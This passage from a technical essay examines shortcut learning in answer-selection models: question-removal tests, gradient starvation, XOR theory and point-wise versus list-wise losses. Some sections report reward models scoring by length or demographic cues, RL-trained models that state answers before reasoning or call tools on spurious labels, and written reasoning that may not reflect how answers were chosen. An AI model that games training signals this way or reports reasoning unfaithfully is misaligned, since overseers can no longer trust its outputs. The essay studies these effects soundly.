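Han and Wang's second experiment avoids this problem. They wrote a new alternative for each of 500 premises, so that one alternative was a plausible cause and the other a plausible effect. The premise about the accident now had the alternatives "I felt guilty" and "I was absent-minded". They then asked for both the cause and the effect, so a model that ignores the question gets exactly one of the two right. BERT scored 51.5%, close to the 50% that such a model would score. DeBERTa scored 72.3%, RoBERTa 73.0% and ALBERT 80.5%, so these three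 distinguished causes from effects, but much less reliably than their scores on the ordinary test suggest. ALBERT's score had also fallen the most when they randomized the question, as one would expect of the model that used the question most.

In *Are Prompt-based Models Clueless?*, Kavumba, Takahashi and Oda (2022) kept the question intact but scrambled the words in the alternatives. For example, "She worried she would catch the flu" became "She would she catch the worried flu". RoBERTa still chose the correct alternative 78% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers take this as evidence of superficial cues that link the question to the answer.

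Some of the 78% may be less superficial than that. Another COPA item asks why a stain came out of a shirt and offers "I bleached the shirt" and "I patched the shirt". The word "bleached" is associated with stains in any word order, and knowing this is part of the common sense that COPA is supposed to test. Scrambling shows that RoBERTa could often answer without grammar, but the model may still have used the meanings of the words.

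### Large language models without the question

In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) tested four open language models, including LLaMA-2 70B, on prompts that contained the answer options but no question. They used three benchmarks with four options per item: ARC (school science), MMLU (academic and professional subjects) and HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation of a text). The prompts included 5 to 25 solved examples, also without questions. In 11 of the 12 model-benchmark combinations, accuracy was significantly above the majority baseline, which is the accuracy from always choosing the option letter that is most often correct. The largest gain over this baseline was 33 percentage points, for LLaMA-2 on HellaSwag, where it was right 58.5% of the time.

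HellaSwag has an obvious source of cues because people wrote the right answers and a language model wrote the wrong ones. Balepur and colleagues also trained T5, a smaller model, on the options alone. It scored 72.1% on HellaSwag but stayed close to the majority baseline on ARC. They infer that the large models did well on ARC by using knowledge from their earlier training rather than patterns in the dataset, but T5 may have had too few ARC examples to learn those patterns.

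The researchers tested three explanations for the results. The simplest was that the models had memorized the answers. To check, they showed the models each question with the right answer printed next to all four letters, with four blank options, or with no options. Only a model that had seen the item before could then name the right letter, except by guessing. The models beat the majority baseline only once, and barely. This makes word-for-word memorization unlikely, but the test would not detect a model that had learned the items with the options in another order.

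The second explanation concerned how the models use the options. A model may favour an option for its own wording, which is how a phrasing cue works, or it may compare the options with each other and pick, say, the only even number among three odd ones. To separate these, Balepur and colleagues showed the models one option at a time and asked whether it was true or false. They converted the verdicts into a score for the whole item, where m is the number of options that the model called true:

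- 1/4 if m = 0, because the model would have to guess.
- 0 if m > 0 but the right option is not among those m.
- 1/m if the right option is among them.

For example, a model that calls two options true gets 1/2 if one of them is right. Falcon, one of the four models, was left out because it did very badly on this task. On ARC and MMLU, the other three scored lower when they judged each option separately than when they saw all four together, so preferences for individual options can't fully explain their success. On HellaSwag, LLaMA-2 also scored lower with separate options, but Mixtral and Phi-2 scored higher. Those two may have relied mainly on the wording of single options, or they may have had trouble with HellaSwag's long lists.

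The third explanation was that a model infers the question from the options. The researchers had each model write a question to fit the options and then answer it. In one ARC item, the options describe what might happen to a wooden log, including that it "changes into other types of matter and energy". LLaMA-2 wrote a question about what happens to the energy stored in wood when it burns, and picked the right option.

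This procedure was about as accurate as choosing directly on ARC and MMLU. In 11 of 12 cases, it was more accurate than giving the model a random question from the test, so the invented questions were useful. In a sample from ARC, Balepur and colleagues looked at 43 cases where LLaMA-2 had chosen correctly and the question it invented had an answer among the options. In 42% of them, the invented question had the same meaning as the original.

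These results don't prove that a model infers a question without being told to. The two procedures tended to succeed on the same items, but the agreement was only moderate, averaging 0.32 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Balepur and colleagues conclude that question inference may be one of several strategies and that phrasing cues could account for the rest.

Results for newer models are similarly mixed. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) covers 12 models that write out their reasoning before they answer. When the models were given only the options, their written reasoning included recalling facts and eliminating options, but also shallow strategies such as picking the one item that doesn't belong in a kitchen. The written reasoning may not match the process that produced the answer, so it is better evidence that the models can use these strategies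 than that they used them to choose their answers.

*No Question, No Passage, No Problem* extends the test to reading comprehension by removing both the question and the passage. The models still beat the majority baseline on all five benchmarks. Their accuracy was similar whether they chose an answer directly, eliminated options one by one, or invented a passage that would justify an option. The researchers interpret this as a sign of genuine reasoning, but a model can also eliminate an option because of its wording, so similar accuracy does not rule out the use of phrasing cues.

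### Removing essential facts from causal questions

*Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (Clarke, Karn and colleagues, October 2026) reports a related experiment with much stronger models. The experiment used CLADDER, a program that generates yes-or-no questions about cause and effect. Each item describes a situation, states which things affect which others, lists some probabilities, and asks a question such as whether one event makes another more likely. The experiment also shows whether a model needs the information on which the answer should depend, although the task is not answer selection.

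When Clarke and colleagues removed the background, the description of what affects what, or both, the accuracy of five frontier models fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 points. They then removed the first probability, the second, or all of them. They expected accuracy to fall to 50%, since nobody can calculate the answers without those numbers, but it stayed 11 to 21 points higher.

They also found patterns that could explain this. In many items, comparing the first two probabilities and checking whether the question says "increase" or "decrease" is enough to find the answer. A random forest, a simple type of classifier, reached 87% using surface features such as text length and whether certain phrases appear. Single words could also matter a great deal to a large model. GPT-5.2 answered one item correctly in all 100 runs, but after they deleted "hard" from "hard-working", it was wrong in nearly every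 run.

Clarke and colleagues think the models have probably learned CLADDER's patterns from copies of its data online. Their strongest evidence is that the frontier models scored between 48.6% and 52.2% on CounterBench, a second benchmark of similar design. GPT-5.5, for instance, got 94.7% on CLADDER and 50.3% on CounterBench when it could reason before answering.

However, 50% is not quite the right baseline for the items without probabilities. In one type of CLADDER question, one variable has no effect on the other whatever the probabilities are, so a model that understands causation can answer without them. Everyday knowledge may help with other items. Some of the 11 to 21 points could therefore come from sound reasoning or general knowledge, but neither can explain why deleting "hard" would reverse an answer.

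### Reward models and the prompt

Reward models do a task similar to answer selection. They score whole responses to a user's prompt, and developers use the scores to train other language models. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) lists length, the number of paragraphs and exclamation marks among the cues that can raise a score. A model could give higher scores for all of these without using the prompt.

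At least some reward models do use the prompt when scoring a response. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) scored identical responses under two versions of a prompt that differed only in a demographic attribute. Responses written for prompts that mentioned a white person scored 0.331 higher with that prompt than with the version that mentioned a Black person. Responses written for the version that mentioned a Black person also scored higher with the prompt that mentioned a white person, but only by 0.153. Half the difference between these figures, about 0.09, is a bonus for having the prompt that the response was written for. The rest of the 0.331, about 0.24, is a preference for the prompt that mentioned a white person, so the model was also using a demographic attribute that it should have ignored.

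*Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) reports a larger effect. It tested whether five reward models preferred the better of two items from ETHICS, a test of moral judgment. On one part of the test, the models were right 41.7% to 58.5% of the time when the items were presented as responses to a fixed yes-or-no question, and 69.3% to 78.7% of the time with an instruction that suited the task.

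These experiments show that the prompt can change a score, but not that the score depends on whether the response answers the prompt. A test closer to those above would score the same pairs of responses with and without the prompt and count how often the preferred response changes. The most useful pairs would contain two good responses, only one of which answers the prompt, because a model could not reliably pick the right one by general quality alone.

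### What accuracy without the question can prove

High accuracy without the question shows that the remaining text contains useful information, but not that a model uses this information when it also has the question. Suppose a model that sees only the candidate answers gets 60 of 100 why-questions right, and a second model, trained with the questions, gets 90 right. The second model may choose by connectives in those 60 cases and use the question in the other 30, or it may use the question every time. The first model's accuracy would be 60% either way, because it is a separate model.

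In a 2022 study by Kavumba and colleagues, a RoBERTa model trained on very few complete COPA items hardly used the cues in the answers. Earlier work had identified the items with such cues by testing whether a RoBERTa model trained on the answers alone could solve them. With eight training examples, the model scored 79.1% on the items with cues and 77.4% on those without. With 100 examples, the scores were 84.6% and 80.0%, so the model benefited noticeably from the cues only when it had more examples.

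Success without the question is also harder to interpret for a capable model than it was for BERT. LLaMA-2 did better on the options alone as it grew from 7 to 70 billion parameters. Balepur and colleagues suggest that larger models may exploit cues more, but larger models may also be better at guessing the question. In the bridge example, a model that sees one sentence about a closed bridge and another about cracked cables could guess that the question is why the bridge closed. It would then choose the right candidate without using a phrasing cue.

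A model that scores low without the question may still use shortcuts, because some cues work only in combination with part of the question. The version of RoBERTa trained on eight examples scored 83.0% on the COPA items that RoBERTa had solved with scrambled alternatives, and 55.7% on the others. These cues depend on words in the premise, so a test that shows only the alternatives can't reveal them.

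The same could happen with "due to". Imagine a test with 50 why-questions and 50 when-questions, each with two candidates. Only the right candidate contains "due to" in the why-questions, and only the wrong one does in the when-questions. A model that relies on the phrase gets 50% without the question and 100% with only the question's first word. A tester who compared the candidates alone with the full input would conclude that the question is essential, although the model needs just one word of it. Sen and Saffari's method of cutting the question to its first word would reveal the shortcut, particularly if the tester also trained a model on the shortened questions so that the missing words themselves did not cause errors.

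## Why does training teach the shortcut before the intended skill?

Gradient descent trains a model such as BERT for answer selection in many small steps. Each step measures how wrong the model's scores are on a batch of examples and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. If "due to" separates most correct candidates from most incorrect ones, relying more on the phrase reduces the error quickly. Nothing in the procedure favours a change that improves the model's reading over one that only exploits the phrase.

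### Solved examples teach little

The measure of error is called the loss. A common loss for point-wise scoring is cross-entropy:

loss = −y log s − (1 − y) log(1 − s)

The candidate's score is s = σ(z), where z = w · h + b, as in the first section, and y is 1 if the candidate is correct and 0 if it is not. The slope of the loss with respect to z is s − y. For a correct candidate, training therefore pushes z upwards with a strength of 0.5 when the score is 0.5, but only 0.05 when the score is 0.95.

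Suppose a model trains on a set like the 100 invented why-questions in the first section, where a connective is enough to solve 90 and the other ten resemble the bridge question. If every correct candidate starts with a score of 0.5, their combined push is 100 × 0.5 = 50. The model then learns to rely on connectives, and say the 90 correct candidates that contain one rise to 0.95 while the other ten fall to 0.2. The combined push drops to 90 × 0.05 + 10 × 0.8 = 12.5. A sentence such as "The school closed on Monday due to a burst pipe" could still teach the model that burst pipes close schools, but its push has fallen from 0.5 to 0.05.

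The push from the correct candidate for the bridge question has grown from 0.5 to 0.8. Unsolved examples therefore keep contributing, but there are only ten, and each requires different knowledge. A large network can also reduce the loss on these ten examples by memorizing them.

*Gradient Starvation* (2020) describes how a feature that a network learns quickly deprives other features of the gradient they need. In one experiment, a small network used both coordinates to separate two classes of points on a plane. When the researchers shifted the points slightly so that the horizontal coordinate alone was just enough to separate them, the network ignored the vertical one. Neither longer training nor standard regularization methods changed this. The paper also proves, for a simplified network with two features, that strengthening the dominant feature can weaken the network's final response to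 the other. But ignoring weaker features can prevent overfitting if the dominant feature is just as reliable in the test data.

### Why the cue comes first

Gradient starvation explains why the model learns the second feature poorly, but not why it learns the cue first. One reason is that "due to" looks the same in every candidate answer that contains it, so many examples push the same weights in the same direction. The relation between a question and its reason looks different each time, and the model has to combine words from the question and the candidate to detect it.

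Two questions, "Why did the bridge close?" and "Why was the ferry cancelled?", can each be paired with two candidate answers, one about cracks in the cables and one about high winds. The cracks explain only the bridge closure, and the winds explain only the ferry cancellation. Each question and each candidate appears in one correct pair and one incorrect pair, so neither the question nor the candidate alone predicts whether a pair is correct. Logicians call this pattern exclusive or (XOR).

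In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) analysed a small network trained on such a problem with a shortcut added. Each example has d inputs, all either +1 or −1. The label depends on whether the first two inputs differ (their XOR), but the third input alone matches the label in a fraction 1 − λ of the examples. They prove that the network learns the third input first and exponentially fast. This learning slows once the network classifies most examples confidently, but the XOR pattern remains suppressed.

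The full theorem requires λ to shrink towards zero as d grows. Accuracy then approaches 100% on examples where the shortcut works and 0% on those where it fails, even with roughly enough data to learn XOR if there were no shortcut. The 100 invented why-questions correspond to a λ of 0.1, which the theorem does not strictly cover, but the XOR pattern was still greatly suppressed in a simulation with that λ and 100 inputs. For a fixed λ, LaBonte and Muthukumar found preliminary evidence that the network can eventually learn XOR without forgetting the shortcut.

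Experiments with images show the same preference. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020), networks trained on images that combined a handwritten digit with a photograph relied entirely on the digit, although a network trained on the photographs alone reached 95.4% accuracy. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) describes a network that first learned to use a digit's colour and only later relied mainly on the digit itself.

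### The same question with and without a shortcut

In *Why Machine Reading Comprehension Models Learn Shortcuts?*, Lai, Zhang and colleagues (2021) tested whether question-answering models learn shortcuts first. Their models marked the answer in a passage rather than choosing it from a list. Existing datasets did not record which questions had a shortcut, so the researchers built two new ones from SQuAD. Every item had a shortcut version and a challenging version, which required the model to recognize a paraphrase.

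In the first dataset, QWM-Para, the shortcut is to match the question word to a type of answer, such as "when" to a date. Lai and colleagues reworded each question by machine-translating it from English to German, then to Chinese and back to English. They kept the reworded question only if at most 25% of its content words appeared in the answer sentence. One question asks when Luther graduated. The challenging version of the passage gives two years, 1501 for entering university and 1506 for receiving his master's degree, so a model must connect "graduate" with receiving a degree. The shortcut version omits the sentence with 1501, which leaves 1506 as the only date.

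The second dataset, SpM-Para, concerns word overlap. It was built from questions that shared at least 75% of their content words with the answer sentence. The challenging version replaced that sentence with a paraphrase, while the shortcut version contained both the original and the paraphrase. The two datasets had 6,306 and 7,562 training items. In a manual check of 80 questions, 76 had a correct answer. Of the 36 answerable challenging questions, 30 required paraphrasing.

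To measure how hard each version was to learn, Lai and colleagues trained BERT on one version at a time. On QWM-Para, BERT took 250 training steps to reach an F1 score of 90% on its training data with the shortcut version and 350 with the challenging one. They then fixed the number of steps and hid part of BERT's last layer to imitate a model with fewer parameters. BERT needed 96 visible units to reach 91% on the shortcut version and 384 on the challenging one. Results on SpM-Para followed the same pattern.

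Next, they trained BERT and an older model, BiDAF, on mixes of the versions, varying the share of shortcut questions from 0% to 90%. As the share rose, both models did worse on challenging test questions, while their scores on shortcut questions stayed fairly steady. On QWM-Para, BiDAF's score on challenging questions fell from 69% to 55%.

Part of this fall may have occurred just because the model saw fewer paraphrases in training. The training set stayed the same size, so when shortcut questions made up 90% of it, only about 630 challenging questions remained. Training on those 630 questions alone would show how much of the loss the shortcut questions caused.

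The learning curves give more direct evidence that models learn the shortcut first. In every setting, scores on shortcut questions rose much faster early in training. When 90% of the training questions were shortcut questions, BiDAF reached about 85% on the shortcut questions in QWM-Para, but its score on the challenging ones stayed fairly flat for the next 800 steps. When the share was 10%, the gap between the two scores peaked at 27 points and then narrowed to 24. On one SpM-Para question, about why certain defections occur, BERT trained with a 10% share answered the shortcut version correctly after 380 steps and the challenging version only after 630.

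Lai and colleagues suggest that the few questions left unsolved provide too little training signal for a model to learn paraphrasing. This fits the arithmetic above, but they offer it as a guess and did not measure gradients. The 24-point gap also shows that a high share of shortcut questions explains only part of the difference. A passage with only one date is easier even for a model that can recognize paraphrases.

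### Some shortcuts are easier to learn than others

Shinoda and colleagues compared shortcuts with each other, using their split of each dataset into shortcut and anti-shortcut examples. Fixed rules made the split, so it did not depend on training another model. For datasets where the model marks an answer in a passage, they tested three shortcuts:

- Answer position means looking in the first sentence.
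- Word matching means looking in the sentence that shares the longest sequence of words with the question.
- Type matching means picking the only name, date or other entity of the type the question asks for.

For multiple-choice tests, they compared the word-label and overlap rules from the first section. They trained BERT and RoBERTa only on examples that every shortcut solved, then tested them on examples that just one shortcut solved. For instance, if a model scores high on examples that can be solved only by using answer position, it has learned to use position.

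When marking answers in a passage, models preferred the answer-position shortcut. In multiple-choice tests, they favored word overlap early in training but ended up preferring the word-label rule. Shinoda and colleagues suggest that a transformer's attention can already detect repeated words, while learning that a particular word goes with correct options takes hundreds of steps. The models also learned mixtures of shortcuts, and RoBERTa did better than BERT on passage questions that none of the three shortcuts solved. The two models have the same architecture, so their pretrained weights evidently matter too.

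The word-label result is the closest to a "due to" cue, because both rules depend on fixed wording in an option and can ignore the question. The experiments used only the top-ranked word in each dataset, which was "and" in RACE and "a" in ReClor, a test of logical reasoning. ReClor's second-ranked word was "result", which occurs in the connective "as a result", but the ranking counts single words, so it doesn't show how often "result" was part of that phrase. Unlike "and", "due to" is also real evidence that an option gives a reason.

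To explain why models prefer some shortcuts to others, Shinoda and colleagues took models that used a given shortcut, changed their weights in two random directions and plotted the loss. The preferred shortcuts tended to lie in regions where the loss was lower and changed less when the weights changed slightly. Gradient descent may find such regions more easily. But the plots show only two of millions of directions, and the researchers compared them by eye.

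They also measured learnability as a description length, the number of bits needed to send someone the right answers if that person already has the questions. The procedure trains a model on a small first portion of the data, uses it to predict the next portion, adds that portion to the training data and repeats. The total cost is

L = Σᵢ Σₙ −log₂ pᵢ(yₙ | xₙ)

where pᵢ(yₙ | xₙ) is the probability that the model trained on the first i portions gives to the right answer yₙ for input xₙ in the next portion. A right answer with a probability of 1/4 costs 2 bits, and one with a probability close to 1 costs almost nothing. A model that learns a reliable rule early therefore has a low total. The table gives the results in thousands of bits, for data that only the named shortcut solves.

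| Dataset | Shortcut | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 1.1 | Answer position | 4.65 | 4.22 |
| SQuAD 1.1 | Word matching | 4.94 | 3.73 |
| SQuAD 1.1 | Type matching | 5.75 | 4.52 |
| Natural Questions | Answer position | 6.28 | 5.37 |
| Natural Questions | Word matching | 12.24 | 9.08 |
| Natural Questions | Type matching | 11.76 | 8.83 |
| RACE | Word-label | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| RACE | Overlap | 4.16 | 3.55 |
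| ReClor | Word-label | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| ReClor | Overlap | 0.55 | 0.52 |

Figures are comparable only within a dataset, because the datasets differ in size. The RACE sample had 3,000 questions with four options each, so guessing would take 6,000 bits. BERT took only 520 bits when the word "and" marked the correct answer, compared with 4,160 when overlap marked it. ReClor had only 300 questions, for which guessing takes 600 bits, so BERT's 550 bits for overlap means that it had barely learned that rule. The only exception to the preference order was RoBERTa on SQuAD, where word matching took fewer bits than answer position.

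Shinoda and colleagues then varied the share of anti-shortcut examples in BERT's training data. Scores on shortcut and anti-shortcut examples became equal at 70% for answer position, 80% for the word-label rule and 90% for overlap. For word matching and type matching, scores stayed higher on shortcut examples at almost every share. The researchers conclude that fewer anti-shortcut examples are needed to counter easily learned shortcuts, and that rebalancing the data alone cannot remove the others. But earlier work they cite, on simple grammatical tasks, had found that more such examples are needed for cues that are easier to extract.

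The 80% share is less surprising on a four-option test. Suppose exactly one option in each question contains "and". If that option is correct in 25% of the questions, the word carries no information about the answer, and 75% of the examples are anti-shortcut, which is close to the measured 80%. For overlap, equality came only at 90%, well after the rule had stopped being useful. This may be because transformers start out with a tendency to match words, or because questions whose correct option shares few words with the passage are harder.

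### Evidence from large language models

Both studies used models of BERT's generation or older, trained on data that the researchers had edited or selected to make the shortcuts unusually clear. Evidence on larger models is more mixed, and none of it measures how an answer selector's reliance on a connective changes during training.

*The Depth Ceiling* (2026) reports that two versions of Qwen 2.5, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, learned a planning task on graphs in the same two stages as a small transformer trained from scratch. All failures occurred in the second stage. This suggests that large models can also learn the easy part of a task before the hard part, but this task did not involve choosing answers by their wording.

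In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) used a cue more like "due to". They trained Llama models with 3 to 70 billion parameters to answer questions about documents. In one setting, preferred answers contained a particular word, such as "was", and rejected answers did not. They compared training sets in which 10% or 90% of the examples had such a pattern. Across the tasks, accuracy was often lower at 90% than at 10%, but sometimes it was the same or higher. The study compares finished models, so it can't show whether they learned the cue before the intended skill.

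More data may also change what a model learns. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, argue that a network moves from a simple shortcut to a complex feature once the better predictions outweigh the extra complexity. Suppose the complex rule takes 1,000 more bits to describe but saves 0.1 bits per example by predicting the labels better. Its total description becomes shorter after 10,000 examples. If the shortcut already predicts nearly every training label, a better rule can save very little per example, so this account also implies that a model can keep using a very reliable cue until the training set is very large.

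Reinforcement learning, in which a model produces attempts and is rewarded for successful ones, can reverse this order. *Med-RLVR* (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on medical multiple-choice questions. The model first learned the required format and began to reason more concisely. It only later began to state the answer at the start of its reasoning and justify it afterwards. This shortcut bypasses reasoning rather than exploiting a phrasing cue.

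Reinforcement learning can only reward what a model already tries, so a shortcut that the model rarely tries may take a long time to spread. *Reshaping Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) found that reinforcement learning mainly makes a model choose its more successful reasoning patterns more often, while the success rate of each pattern often stays about the same. *The Paradox of Outcome Optimization* (2026) derives that training on outcomes favours shortcuts over the causal feature, but it assumes that shortcuts take far less optimization to learn. In *Med-RLVR*, the shortcut appeared late in training, which suggests that this assumption does not always hold.

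Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report the most controlled experiment, in *Spurious Tool Use*. They used reinforcement learning to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 500 factual questions, where web search is useful, and 500 mathematics problems, where running code is. In one version, every factual question began with a meaningless label that looked like a web index number. When they added this label to school mathematics problems after training, the model's rate of search calls rose from 0.9% to 40.1%.

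Labels that suggested code, which were attached to the mathematics problems, had no comparable effect on factual questions. During training, the model improved from about 45% to 75% on factual questions but hardly improved at mathematics. Yang and colleagues infer that a model links a cue to a tool only once it can use that tool well. They did not track the cue's effect during training, so they cannot tell whether the skill came first or developed together with the cue's effect.

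The cue's meaning also mattered. When the code-like labels accompanied the factual questions instead, they increased search calls on mathematics problems by at most 3.5 percentage points. If answer selectors behave similarly, they might learn to associate "due to" with why-questions more readily than they would an arbitrary word, because the phrase already fits such questions.

Yang and colleagues also varied how reliably an instruction about the answer's format predicted a factual question. On the harder mathematics problems, this cue raised search calls by 21.7 points when all the training examples containing it were factual questions, and by 11.7 points when 80% were. The effect disappeared at 70%. Each result comes from a single training run of 30 steps, so the sharp drop between 80% and 70% may not hold for other cues or longer training.

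## Does scoring each candidate separately encourage the shortcut?

Most answer selectors score one candidate at a time. When such a model gives the ferry sentence a high score for containing "due to", it can't compare it with the sentence about cracked cables, which explains the closure better. Separate scoring is therefore an obvious possible cause of the shortcut. Bonadiman and Moschitti criticised the design in 2020 because re-ranking concerns a whole list, while most systems reduce it to a series of yes-or-no decisions. They objected that these systems miss the order of the candidates and the relations between them, not that they rely on phrasing.

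Designers choose both which loss to minimise in training and how much of the candidate list the model can read when it computes a score. The loss can cover the whole list even if the model reads only one candidate at a time.

### Point-wise, pairwise and list-wise losses

As in the previous section, zᵢ is the raw score of candidate i and yᵢ is its label, 1 or 0. The point-wise loss is the cross-entropy from that section, summed over a question's candidates.

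A pairwise loss takes a correct candidate with score z⁺ and an incorrect one with score z⁻, and depends only on the difference between them. A common form is

L_pair = log(1 + exp(−(z⁺ − z⁻)))

A list-wise loss covers all the candidates for a question together. A function called softmax first turns their scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

L_list = −(1/m) Σᵢ yᵢ log pᵢ

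Here m is the number of correct candidates. Suppose a model scores the bridge question's three candidates at 2.0 for A (the ferry), 0.5 for B (the cracks) and −1.0 for C (the dates). The table shows the slope of each loss with respect to each score. Training lowers a score when its slope is positive and raises it when the slope is negative.

| Candidate | Score | Point-wise | Pairwise, both pairs added | List-wise |
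|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (wrong) | 2.0 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| B (right) | 0.5 | −0.38 | −1.00 | −0.82 |
| C (wrong) | −1.0 | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.04 |

The point-wise slope for B is σ(0.5) − 1 = −0.38, which depends only on B's own score. The list-wise slope is p_B − 1 = 0.18 − 1 = −0.82, which is this steep because A outranks B. If A's score were −2.0, B would rank first and its list-wise slope would shrink to −0.23, while its point-wise slope would stay at −0.38.

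This is a point in favour of list-wise training. Consider an easy question whose correct candidate contains "due to" and scores 2.0, while two wrong candidates score −1.0. The slope for the correct candidate is −0.12 with the point-wise loss and −0.09 with the list-wise loss. The point-wise loss therefore pushes B about three times as hard as this candidate, and the list-wise loss pushes B about nine times as hard. The list-wise loss gives relatively more weight to questions on which the cue misleads the model, which might offset some of the gradient starvation described in the previous section. But a stronger push doesn't determine what the model learns from B, and a large network could still just memorise it.

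### What the model can read

A model trained with a list-wise loss can still score each candidate separately, with softmax applied to the resulting scores. The other candidates then affect how training changes the weights, but they aren't part of the model's input, so the trained model computes each candidate's score from the question and that candidate alone. Bonadiman and Moschitti make this point about pairwise losses, which compare candidates only "at the score level" and leave the model effectively point-wise. Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) add in *When Should Decision Models Compare Candidates?* that softmax makes the probabilities depend on each other but can't change the order of separately computed scores.

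Conversely, a model trained with a point-wise loss can still use the other answers when it scores each one. *Answer Ranking for Product-Related Questions via Multiple Semantic Relations Modeling* (Zhang, Deng and Lam, 2020) describes such a model, MUSE, which ranks shoppers' answers to questions about products. MUSE passes information between the answers, and between answers and product reviews. Replacing its point-wise loss with a list-wise one raised precision at 1 from 50.4% to 53.9% for electronics, but by less than one percentage point for home and sports products.

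Bonadiman and Moschitti varied both choices. They started with Cosinet, a small network that scores each candidate separately, and trained it with a point-wise and then a list-wise loss. They then added a recurrent layer that carries information from one candidate to the next, running both forwards and backwards through their original order. The second column of the table gives the precision at 1 from always choosing the first candidate.

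| Dataset and measure | First candidate | Point-wise loss | List-wise loss | List-wise loss and recurrent layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiQA, MAP | 46.1% | 70.95% | 71.22% | 75.62% |
| Natural Questions, MAP | 46.1% | 69.74% | 68.16% | 73.28% |
| SQuAD, precision at 1 | 30.5% | 86.18% | 85.12% | 86.18% |

Changing only the loss to a list-wise one made little difference on WikiQA and slightly lowered the scores on the other two datasets. Adding a recurrent layer, which lets the model process the candidates as a list, improved the scores on both datasets where the first candidate is often correct. On SQuAD, where position is less informative, the layer only reversed the drop caused by the list-wise loss.

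This pattern suggests that the recurrent layer mainly learned where answers tend to be, as it was meant to. Preferring the opening of an encyclopedia article is reasonable when the article puts the most general information first, but a model can apply that preference without using the question. Joint reading improved accuracy here, probably in part because it let the model use another regularity in the data. Testing the model on shuffled candidates would show how much of the improvement came from sentence order.

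### Why comparison does not cancel a phrasing cue

The following derivation is the author's own and not a published result. A model's raw score for question q and candidate c can always be written as

s(q, c) = a(q) + g(c) + h(q, c)

where a depends only on the question, g depends only on the candidate, and h is the part that depends on how the two fit together. To make the split unique, let a(q) be the average score of all candidates for that question, and g(c) the candidate's average score over all questions minus the overall average. The remainder is h.

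Suppose a model scores candidates A and B for two questions, "Why did the bridge close in March?" and "Why was the ferry cancelled?"

| | Bridge question | Ferry question | Average | g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, "The ferry was cancelled due to high winds." | 2.0 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 1.25 |
| B, "Inspectors had found cracks in two cables." | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1.25 |
| Average, a | 1.25 | 2.25 | 1.75 | |

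For the bridge question, h is 2.0 − 1.25 − 1.25 = −0.5 for A and 0.5 − 1.25 + 1.25 = 0.5 for B. For the ferry question, the signs are reversed. So h, the part of the score that matches candidates to questions, is 1.0 higher for the right candidate both times. But g is 2.5 higher for A on every question, so the model chooses A for both and gets the bridge question wrong. The model has learned something about which reason explains which event, but its bias toward A's wording outweighs what it has learned.

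The model's choice depends on the difference between the two scores:

s(q, A) − s(q, B) = g(A) − g(B) + h(q, A) − h(q, B)

The term a(q) cancels, as it does in the softmax formula, where every exponential contains the same factor exp(a(q)), but g remains. A pairwise or list-wise loss therefore removes a preference for certain questions, which could never affect a ranking, but leaves a preference for certain candidates.

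The same can be shown for the weight that a model puts on "due to". Suppose each question has n candidates, one of them right, and the phrase occurs in a share u of right candidates and a share v of wrong ones. Early in training, the model gives every candidate in a list the same probability, 1/n. The average slope of the list-wise loss with respect to the weight on the phrase is then

(1/n − 1) · u + (n − 1) · (1/n) · v = −((n − 1)/n) · (u − v)

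In the invented collection of why-questions, the shares are 40% and 5%. With ten candidates per question, the slope is −0.9 × 0.35 = −0.315, so training raises the phrase's weight. A point-wise model that has learned only that one candidate in ten is right gives each a score of 0.1. Its slope is also −0.315, so at this stage training raises the weight equally under both losses.

If wrong candidates contain "due to" as often as right ones, u − v is zero and neither loss rewards the phrase. If every candidate in a list contains it, the phrase adds the same amount to each score and can't affect the choice. Including enough wrong candidates that share the cue therefore removes the incentive under either loss.

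The losses do differ when the cue varies between questions rather than within them. Suppose 30% of candidates for why-questions are right but only 10% of candidates for who-questions, and "due to" occurs in 40% of the why-candidates and 5% of the who-candidates, equally often in right and wrong ones. The phrase doesn't help to pick the right answer within any one list, but over equal numbers of both kinds of candidate, those with the phrase are right 28% of the time and those without it 18% of the time. A point-wise loss therefore rewards the model for using the phrase, at least until the model learns to give all candidates for why-questions a higher score. A list-wise loss doesn't, because it only compares candidates for the same question.

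A list-wise loss can't use a question that has no correct candidate, like most of those in WikiQA, because there is no candidate whose softmax probability should be raised. If a candidate for such a question contains "due to", only a model trained with a point-wise loss can learn from this example of the phrase in a wrong answer.

### Letting candidates support each other

Whether a sentence explains why the bridge closed doesn't depend on the other sentences in the list, so an ideal selector could score each one separately. But the other candidates may be useful evidence for an imperfect selector. Zhang, Vu and Moschitti (2021), in *Joint Models for Answer Verification in Question Answering Systems*, borrowed this idea from fact-checking programs, which look for sentences that support or contradict a claim.

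Their answer-support model re-ranks the best candidates from TANDA, the point-wise selector from 2019. For each candidate t, one transformer reads t with the question, as TANDA does. Another reads t with each of three other candidates and learns to predict whether both are correct, only one is, or neither is. The model keeps the largest value at each position across the three resulting vectors, appends the result to the vector for t and the question, and computes the score from both.

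With the smaller version of RoBERTa, precision at 1 rose from 81.9% to 84.4% on WikiQA and from 91.2% to 97.1% on TREC-QA. Both test sets are small, so these gains amount to about six questions on WikiQA and four on TREC-QA. With the larger version, precision at 1 rose from 87.2% to 89.7% on WikiQA and did not change on TREC-QA.

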